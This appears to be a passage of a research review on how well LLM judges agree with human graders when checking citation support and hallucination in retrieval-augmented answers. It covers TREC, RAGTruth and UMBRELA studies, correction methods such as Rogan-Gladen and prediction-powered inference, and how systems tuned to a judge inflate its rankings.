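Suppose the reviewer was always right, and the 56% of labels on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed were all correct. GPT-4o would then have been the better grader, labeling about 78% of pairs correctly, compared with about 70% for the assessors.

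Both assumptions are generous. A single reviewer rechecked the disputed pairs and labelled half of them "full support". The assessors had labelled 47% of these pairs "no support", and GPT-4o had labelled about half "partial support". GPT-4o usually gave the higher label in a dispute, so leniency alone would make a reviewer side with it more often. Nobody rechecked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, and some of those labels may be wrong too.

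Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed pairs to Llama 3.1 405B with the same prompt. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. They count this in GPT-4o's favour in their conclusion, although they note that different language models are likely to produce similar labels. Two models that share a bias, such as giving partial support whenever the topic matches, can agree on wrong labels.

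Some of the mistakes appear to be the assessors'. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The assessor marked the sentence as unsupported, although the cited passage gives both ages as 19. Assessors seem to have overlooked facts in the middle or at the end of a passage. Another sentence claimed that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. The assessor marked it as fully supported, but GPT-4o marked it as unsupported, and Thakur and colleagues agree with GPT-4o. They suspect that assessors, like judge models, sometimes relied on what they already knew.

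GPT-4o failed to distinguish police from security specialists and sometimes missed an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence. It also rated sentences as partially supported when they shared only a theme with the passage.

### Two people and three judges on video citations

Newer judges did better in an audit of search answers that cite YouTube videos. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims from Gemini 2.5 Pro, each citing one video. Three judge models compared every claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Two annotators then labelled separate samples:

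| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

The annotators had first labelled 49 claims together and agreed on 87.8% of them, so the judges look roughly as good as a second human annotator. With only 49 claims, the human agreement rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

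Judge models with similar agreement rates can make opposite errors. Compared with annotator 1, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 supported claims as unsupported, and Grok missed 14 unsupported claims. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think GPT-5.2 applied a stricter standard to claims that overstate their source. Across the whole audit, it rejected 12.2% to 18.7% of claims, depending on the subject, mostly for overstatement. The other two judges rejected 3.7% to 6.5%, mostly for specific details that the video's text doesn't contain.

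The agreement percentages don't describe the audit as a whole, because the samples contained a much higher share of rejected claims. Gemini 3 Flash rejected only about 5% of all claims, but those made up about half of each sample. This design is sensible, since a random sample of 100 claims would have contained about five rejected ones, too few to learn much from.

In a balanced sample, annotator 2 confirmed 46 of Gemini's 51 rejections and all 50 of its approvals. At the same rates, agreement across the full set would be over 99%, because approvals are far more common there. However, finding no mistakes among only 50 approvals is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. Gemini approved roughly 11,400 claims, so a 6% error rate would mean it missed almost 700 unsupported claims, more than the 560 or so claims it rejected. A balanced sample is good for checking a judge's rejections,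 but people have to read many more of its approvals to estimate how many unsupported claims it misses.

The same design leaves the gap between GPT-5.2 and the other judges largely untested. The gap comes from claims that GPT-5.2 rejects and Gemini accepts, and the samples probably contain only a handful of these.

Human graders and judge models can also agree and both be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash originally rejected about half of 997 claims without seeing the videos. When Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave it the videos, it accepted 62.6% of the claims, so about 125 of the rejections seem to have been mistakes caused by the missing pictures. A person who read only the transcripts would have made the same mistakes and agreed with the judge.

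### Graders with research degrees

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested a judge model on longer and more technical answers. "Deep research" systems, which search the scientific literature and write long reports, answered real questions about computer science. Five graders, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, picked five to eight central claims in each report and checked whether the excerpts from the cited papers supported each one.

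The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the graders on 69% of verdicts about whether a claim had support and 75% of verdicts about individual citations. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient, as GPT-4o was at TREC. Agreement was well below the audit's 80% to 95%, probably because of the harder material as well as the judge. A scientific claim often combines several findings, and deciding whether a paper fully supports it takes more interpretation than finding a number in a transcript.

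### Agreement about correctness

Judge models agree more closely with human graders when given a reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judge models on 1,994 answers from six datasets, including SQuAD, technical support questions and corporate documents. Three annotators scored each answer 1 if it fully matched the reference, 0.5 if it covered part of it and 0 if it failed or conflicted with it. The annotators had degrees, relevant knowledge and experience of grading such answers, and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before starting.

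The first of Han and colleagues' two tests required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. As in the GroUSE tests, a judge can correlate highly with human scores and still score inaccurately. In their example, a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

The second test uses kappa. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.801. Han and colleagues put each judge in a group with the three annotators and asked whether its agreement with them would stand out:

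z = (judge's average kappa − average human kappa) ÷ standard deviation of the human kappas

The paper calls a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1, meaning the judge agrees with people more than they usually agree with each other. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

These categories depend on very small differences. GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, but Bagel 34B counts as super-consistent with a lower kappa of 0.804. This can happen because the human average changes with the judge in the group. The standard deviation also comes from only three pairs of annotators, so the line between the categories is fragile.

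The ranking is also odd, because Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, came first and second, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Mixtral had written some of the answers in the test, but that can't explain Llama 3's position. These older models seem unlikely to be better at judging the answers. They may happen to give half marks in the same cases as the annotators, which would raise kappa without making their grades more accurate. A model that detected mistakes in the reference answers would score lower on this test.

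The result still supports using a capable judge to compare answers with references, since many models came close to the annotators. The annotators also agreed with each other far more than those who judged support in TRIVIA+, whose kappa was 0.46. The datasets differ, but people probably agree more easily when they compare two answers than when they search long documents.

### A judge stricter than people

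Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, found 88.3% agreement on answers about South Korean fire-safety law. The questions came from a government petition portal, and the National Fire Agency's official replies served as reference answers. GPT-4o graded its own answers against these replies, scoring each 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

| GPT-4o's verdict | People: correct | People: incorrect |
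|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

In almost all the disagreements, GPT-4o rejected an answer that people had accepted. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those they rejected. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, so self-preference would have made it more lenient.

The official replies are often short. Chae and colleagues explain that GPT-4o treated them as the complete truth and penalised answers that added correct details. The human raters could confirm these details because they had the relevant legal documents, while GPT-4o's prompt contained only the official reply. Giving GPT-4o the documents might remove many of its false rejections. It also wrongly accepted a generic answer that did not name the Ministry of National Defense.

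The raters were two of the paper's authors, who argue that the task needed no legal training because they had the official reply and the documents in front of them. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.88). The judge's kappa with the human labels, calculated from the table, was somewhat lower, at about 0.74. The 88.3% is evidence about matching an official answer and doesn't show that GPT-4o agrees with lawyers about the law.

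The choice of statistic also affects how strong the agreement appears. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) describes a judge for systems that help people assess the trustworthiness of news. The judge agreed with human assessors on 86.7% of its answer-level labels, only slightly less than in the fire-safety study, but its kappa was 0.50. AC1, another chance-corrected statistic, was 0.85 for the same labels. AC1 corrects for much less chance agreement when one label dominates, so a reader who sees only AC1 could think the judge nearly perfect.

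### Dietitians, psychologists and physicians

Specialist knowledge matters more when graders have to decide whether advice is good. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group chose the better of two answers, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5 Turbo, to each of 25 requests in its field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers.

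| Field | Experts with each other | Judge with experts | Judge told to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 64% |

Guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement, so the percentages make both the judge and the experts look better than they were. The samples are also small. If the researchers compared the judge with one expert verdict per request, 64% is 16 of 25, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 80%. The four-point gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert would then amount to one request in each field.

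The experts' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called a response harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell the person which condition they probably had. A dietitian objected to an answer that didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often missed such problems and focused on whether the answer followed the request. It also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, while the experts wanted short, plain explanations that wouldn't overwhelm a client.

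None of these answers came with retrieved documents, so the study tested GPT-4's own ability to judge medical advice. Checking whether a retrieved document supports an answer is easier in one respect, because the model only has to compare the two. But an answer that accurately reports its source can still be wrong for the patient.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a medical source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the person's situation. The article describes SourceCheckup, an earlier project that tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in model answers. Valid links did not guarantee full support, even for models that used retrieval. A careful reader or a good judge model can often check support from the text. A physician's training matters most for judging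 adequacy, for example in noticing that a study excluded similar patients or that doctors no longer follow a guideline.

### Does matching people justify replacing them?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling, and a judge that reaches it as good enough to replace them. There is a good argument for this. Suppose each grader gives yes-or-no verdicts, is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two people then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of items. A judge that is right with probability q agrees with a person on

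0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

of items, and this equals 82% only if q is also 0.9. Under these assumptions, equal agreement means equal skill. A perfect judge would agree with people on 90% of items, more often than they agree with each other, so the human figure isn't really a ceiling.

Hwang and colleagues collected both figures for four benchmarks of long research answers, in which graders chose the report they preferred. Their own study covers ScholarQA-CS2, and the others are OpenScholar, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench.

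| Benchmark | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the grading rules differ, but within a row the judge's agreement with experts was sometimes close to the level among experts and once slightly above it. A small gap can mean little, as the first row shows. The graders on ScholarQA-CS2 spent 45 to 50 minutes on each comparison of three reports and still agreed only 55% of the time, so a judge that comes near that level has matched a very inconsistent standard.

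Even if a judge model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, that doesn't justify replacing them with the judge if it makes different kinds of mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim, and each person overlooks a random 20 of the 100 and raises no false alarms. Two people then disagree on about 32 answers, for an agreement rate of 96.8%. A judge that raises no false alarms but always misses the 20 answers whose unsupported claim is a true detail absent from the retrieved passages would have the same agreement rate with a person.

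The agreement is identical, but a second person would catch about 16 of the 20 errors the first person missed, while a second run of the judge would catch none of the errors its first run missed. A company that replaced both people with the judge would miss that type of error every time. If it kept one person and added the judge, it would catch about 96 of the 100 errors, as many as two people would. If people and judges do have different weaknesses, a judge is better used as a second reader than as a replacement for both people.

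The TREC disagreements suggest that human assessors and GPT-4o make partly different errors. Assessors overlooked facts that were in the passage, while GPT-4o gave credit for a shared theme. Judge models also tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) had three judge models grade answers for correctness and for justified refusals to answer. The judges agreed with each other on 89.4% and 92.3% of these verdicts, but the main judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human annotations on only 84%. Adding judges to a panel may therefore increase confidence more than accuracy.

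People also make the same mistakes as each other, as the TRIVIA+ annotators probably did. If two assessors miss errors in the same ten of 100 answers and grade the rest correctly, they agree with each other on all 100, but a flawless judge agrees with them on only 90. A test based on human agreement would rank that judge below a third assessor who misses the same errors.

Readers can't distinguish these cases by the agreement figure alone. Somebody has to read the disagreements, as Thakur and colleagues arranged, and preferably a sample of the agreements too. If the judge and the human grader were equally skilled, they would make similar errors, and neither would be consistently right. If the judge's errors are of one recognisable type, a developer can add a check for it or send those answers to a person.

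Some organisers have already moved people from grading answers to providing reference answers. In another TREC task, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST assessors were originally going to grade answers from the models that participants had ranked highest. Instead, NIST provided reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared every model's answers with them. The organisers could then grade far more answers than people could have read, but they had no assessors' grades with which to check GPT-5 on this material.

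### What the experts were not asked

None of these studies asked graders whether the model had relied on its sources. The TREC assessors compared a sentence with a passage, the fire-safety raters compared an answer with an official reply, and the dietitians and psychologists compared two answers. More expertise wouldn't have helped graders judge this, because a finished text doesn't reliably show whether the model relied on its sources.

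Thakur and colleagues mention that their passages come from the web and are probably in the training data of many models. They are right that this doesn't matter for judging support, but it means that a model could have written many of the fully supported sentences from memory, and neither the assessors nor GPT-4o would have had reason to score them lower.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suspect that when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave precise details that weren't in the videos, those details came from its training. This is plausible, though they acknowledge that they couldn't observe how the system produced its claims. Even if they are right, their count, like RAGChecker's self-knowledge score, misses anything Gemini drew from training that the video also states.

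## What judging errors do to reported rates and rankings

Developers usually publish a rate, such as the share of answers that contain a hallucination, or a ranking of systems, and rarely publish the judge's individual verdicts. A judge that makes many mistakes can get the rate badly wrong and still rank the systems in nearly the right order.

### From single verdicts to a rate

When Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on RAGTruth's questions, its precision was 0.482, its recall was 0.856, and its accuracy was 80.6%. From these figures, we can calculate that about 182 of every 1,000 answers contain a hallucination according to the human labels. The judge flags 156 of them and misses 26, but it also flags 168 of the other 818. The hallucination rate measured by the judge is therefore 32%, compared with 18% from the human labels.

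The share of good answers that a judge passes is its specificity, here 650/818, or 0.795. Recall and specificity together determine what the judge will report:

reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a developer gives the same judge answers from other systems, and its recall and specificity stay the same:

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are right |
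|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.5% | 11% |
| 5% | 23.8% | 18% |
| 18% | 32% | 48% |
| 40% | 47% | 74% |
| 70% | 66% | 91% |

Most of the hallucinations reported for the two best systems are false alarms. If a developer cuts hallucinations from 5% to 3%, a two-fifths reduction, the reported rate falls by only 1.3 points. With 1,000 answers from each system, chance alone could shift the difference between the reported rates by about 3.7 points either way, so the improvement would probably go unnoticed. If people graded the same answers without error, the margin would be about 1.7 points, and the 2-point improvement would be just detectable.

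Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 59%. Grading more answers narrows the margin of error around the raw rate but doesn't correct the bias. In their simulations of a judge with error rates of 30% and 10%, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate.

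### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same derivation:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

For the RAGTruth questions, this is (0.324 + 0.795 − 1) ÷ (0.856 + 0.795 − 1), or 0.119 ÷ 0.651, which is again 18%.

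The developer has to estimate recall and specificity from human-labelled answers, and when hallucinations are rare, small errors in those estimates can greatly change the corrected rate. With 200 labelled good answers, the specificity estimate has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. For the system with a true rate of 5%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 12.5%. The divisor also magnifies errors. It is 0.651 here, but it approaches zero for a judge that is barely better than guessing, which makes the corrected rate meaningless.

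A developer with labelled answers could also ignore the judge and count the hallucinations in them. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge estimate is more precise than this count, assuming that people label a random sample and the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. If the judge's recall and specificity are both 90%, its corrected estimate is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, the estimate is less precise than the count even if both are 95%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on the human count, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

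The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system. Suppose a second system also has a true rate of 5% but copies more of its wording from the passages, so the judge passes 85% of its good answers instead of 79.5%. The judge reports 18.5%. If the developer corrects this with the old specificity, the result is −3%, and the system appears not to hallucinate at all.

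Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which this reversed a comparison. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions, without retrieval. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points below Qwen, mainly because it accepted many of Qwen's wrong answers and rejected many of Gemma's right ones. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points.

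Even with exact error rates, the correction recovers only the rate the human labellers would have reported. RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations, so some of the judge's 168 apparent false alarms are probably actual hallucinations. If 60 of them are, the true rate is 24%, but the formula still returns 18%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from a small random sample of a system's answers that both people and the judge have graded. The judge also grades a much larger sample, and the developer uses the small one to correct the result:

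estimate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's reported rate using a small sample that people also grade. Suppose the judge flags 24% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 300, it flags 72 answers (24%) and people flag 15 (5%). The judge's rate is 19 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 24 − 19, or 5%.

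The small sample has to resemble the large one. If the developer had chosen the 300 answers so that half contained hallucinations, the judge would flag about 53% of them, the correction would be only 3 points, and the estimate would be 21%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula partly because it works with such a sample, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Khattab and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for grading retrieval-augmented systems. A language model writes questions and answers from the developer's documents, including some deliberately bad answers. These examples train three small classifiers, which check whether the passage is relevant, whether the answer is faithful to it and whether the answer addresses the question. The tool then uses prediction-powered inference to correct the classifiers' grades with 150 to 300 human labels.

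In one test of the faithfulness score, people had judged 45.8% of 707 conversational replies faithful to their source. The classifier was right about only 62.5% of the replies, but the estimate corrected with human labels was 47.8%. On 510 examples from a news dataset, the corrected estimate was 83.5% and the true figure was 85.9%. This accuracy probably comes mostly from the human labels, since an estimate from 200 random human labels, with no judge, would typically be off by two to three points.

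A judge adds even less when hallucinations are rare. In the example with 300 human labels and a true rate of 5%, counting the human labels alone gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference widens it to 4.6 because the judge's many false alarms add noise. A refined version, PPI++, gives an uninformative judge less weight and brings the margin down to about 2.3 points, roughly what 340 human labels would give. The 10,000 machine grades thus add as much precision as about 40 extra human labels. At a true rate of 40%, they would add as much as about 200.

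In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

### Why a ranking can survive bad grades

A developer who only wants to choose the best system may not need true rates. Researchers usually compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. They take every pair of systems and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

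τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so if a judge and the assessors order five pairs differently, tau is (40 − 5)/45, or 0.78. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the opposite order is (1 − τ)/2.

If a judge has the same recall and specificity for every system, and does better than guessing, its reported rate rises whenever the true rate does. The judge on RAGTruth's questions would get the rates of all five systems in the table wrong but, given enough answers, would rank them correctly. Averaging over many questions also cancels out errors that don't favour any particular system.

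Saad-Falcon and colleagues found an extreme example when they compared ARES with an early version of Ragas. They mixed good and bad examples in known proportions to imitate nine systems with success rates from 70% to 90%. On one dataset, Ragas was right about the relevance of only 36.4% of passages, but its ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.94, meaning it reversed one pair out of 36. The test was favourable to any grader because all nine imitation systems drew on the same kinds of examples, so the grader would make much the same errors on each. Real systems differ in style and length, so a grader's errors can differ between them. The system that copies its wording has a true rate of 5% and a reported rate of 18.5%, so it would wrongly rank above the system with a true rate of 3% and a reported rate of 22.5%.

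Levy and colleagues rely on rankings for their main conclusions because faithfulness scores changed with the judge. When they replaced GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, their four main pipelines stayed in the same order. This is modest evidence, since two random rankings of four systems would match one time in 24.

A larger comparison comes from RAGTIME, a TREC task in which systems write reports with citations. Its organisers used Auto-ARGUE, a program in which a language model checks whether citations support their sentences and whether the report contains the facts on an assessor's list. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) compares the program's scores with human scores and reports a tau of 0.663 for sentence support and 0.549 for coverage of the listed facts. Even at 0.663, the two sets of scores put roughly one pair in six in opposite orders, though the overview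 describes the agreement as strong.

### Citation support at Rag4Reports

The 2026 Rag4Reports challenge used RAGTIME data to test which automatic graders best reproduce a human ranking of systems. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, entered several graders that students had built for a university course. Their simplest support check came first among all submissions with a tau of 0.56, behind only the organisers' own Auto-ARGUE at 0.64. For each sentence with a citation, the support check uses a small classifier to decide whether the first cited document implies the sentence, then reports the share that pass. A grader that checked whether the retrieved documents covered the topic scored 0.47, a checklist of required content scored 0.30, and ranking reports by length alone scored 0.22.

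Tran and colleagues conclude that citation support is the most essential signal. But the official ranking gave citations a lot of weight, which favoured a grader that measures only citation support. On their development data, this grader had a tau of only 0.25 with coverage of the required facts, while the checklist had 0.67. The students also used different models and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking citations. Another of their graders, which compares every claim with all the retrieved documents, has a tau of 0.555 in one of the paper's tables and 0.291 in another. If the lower figure is right, checking support isn't enough to rank systems well, and the method of checking matters a lot.

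The winning check was also much worse on single topics, where its average tau was 0.17, meaning it put about two in five pairs in the wrong order. Auto-ARGUE still reached 0.61, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

### Should models replace human assessors?

Retrieval researchers disagree about whether rank correlations like these justify replacing human assessors. Most of the dispute is about judging relevance (whether a retrieved passage helps answer the question) rather than whether an answer has support. The arguments also apply to support, because both sides rely on comparing machine rankings with human ones.

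Microsoft's Bing has used language models to grade relevance since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open tool that reproduces the method, and reported high correlations on TREC data from 2019 to 2023. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial of the tool at TREC 2024. NIST assessors graded passages for 27 questions from scratch, and UMBRELA graded the same passages using GPT-4o. The two sets of grades produced very similar rankings of 77 submissions from 19 teams, with a tau of 0.89 on the main measure.

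UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, placing about 110 passages per question in the top two of four grades compared with their 84, but this hardly affected the ranking. Neither letting assessors edit UMBRELA's grades nor filtering out passages it had rejected brought the ranking closer to the fully human one. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the tool can replace fully manual grading for measuring how well whole systems perform. The following year's results, in the TREC 2025 overview by Upadhyay and colleagues, support this for whole systems but show larger deviations on individual questions.

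Before these trials, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that evaluation becomes circular when models grade the output of other models. It also considered the reply that the judge and the retriever differ, because the judge may be too expensive to use for searching or may have information that the retriever lacks. But cost is no obstacle when a system uses the judge only to reorder a few passages.

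Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author of the TREC 2024 study, makes the objection more general in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). In a passage that Clarke and Dietz quote, he writes that "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A program that can decide which passages are relevant is already a retrieval system. If its decisions also serve as the ground truth, no other system can score higher than it, and a system that finds a relevant passage the judge missed will lose marks for it.

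Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the TREC 2024 data. Kendall's tau between the LLM-based and human-based rankings was about 0.85 among the best 60 systems but only 0.51 among the best 20, where the rankings disagreed about nearly a quarter of the pairs. Weak systems are easy to tell apart from strong ones, so including them raises the overall figure. Researchers who want to show progress need to compare the top systems.

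UMBRELA accounts for only part of the drop. The best systems score close together, and 27 questions may be too few to separate them reliably, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. They don't report how well two groups of human assessors would agree about the same 20 systems, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. A team from the University of Waterloo entered a system that deliberately used GPT-4o's relevance grades to order its results. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the human grades. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system reordering its results with UMBRELA's grades. This improved the systems according to the human grades, but it made UMBRELA much less useful for comparing them, with tau falling to 0.63 among the best 60 and 0.38 among the best ten. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA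 and between 0.68 and 0.72 with people, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The simulation is extreme, since few real competitions would have every entrant using the official grades.

The evidence supports using a judge model to rank a wide range of systems that were built without it, but not using it alone to pick the winner among the best few, particularly if their developers could have used the same model.

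### Systems tuned to the judge

The same problem arises with citations. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report-writing system called Crucible and had it discard any sentence that failed Auto-ARGUE's own support check. Its citation-support scores rose by 18% to 20%. When they also gave Crucible the assessors' list of required facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. They don't regard these scores as real achievements. In one task at TREC 2025, this filtering raised their system's machine grades for citation support to nearly perfect, and the filtered versions differed little. In another task, human graders found clear differences between the versions submitted there.

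This can happen without cheating, since many judge prompts are public, and a team may train its system on a judge's grades or build it with the same model because the model is good. Clarke and Dietz cite an experiment by Balog and colleagues in which judge models clearly favoured rankings that language models had produced.

Filtering with a judge can also be worthwhile. One of the researchers who compared two of Crucible's reports found the citations in the filtered version more trustworthy. If the developer of the system with a true rate of 18% withholds every answer the judge flags, 676 of 1,000 answers remain. Of these, 26 contain a hallucination, so the true rate falls to about 4%. If the judge then grades the remaining answers again and gives the same verdicts, the reported rate is zero. The correction formula can't fix this, since it turns zero into −31%. The old recall and specificity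 no longer apply, because the judge misses every remaining hallucination. To find those 26, the developer needs people or a judge that makes different mistakes.
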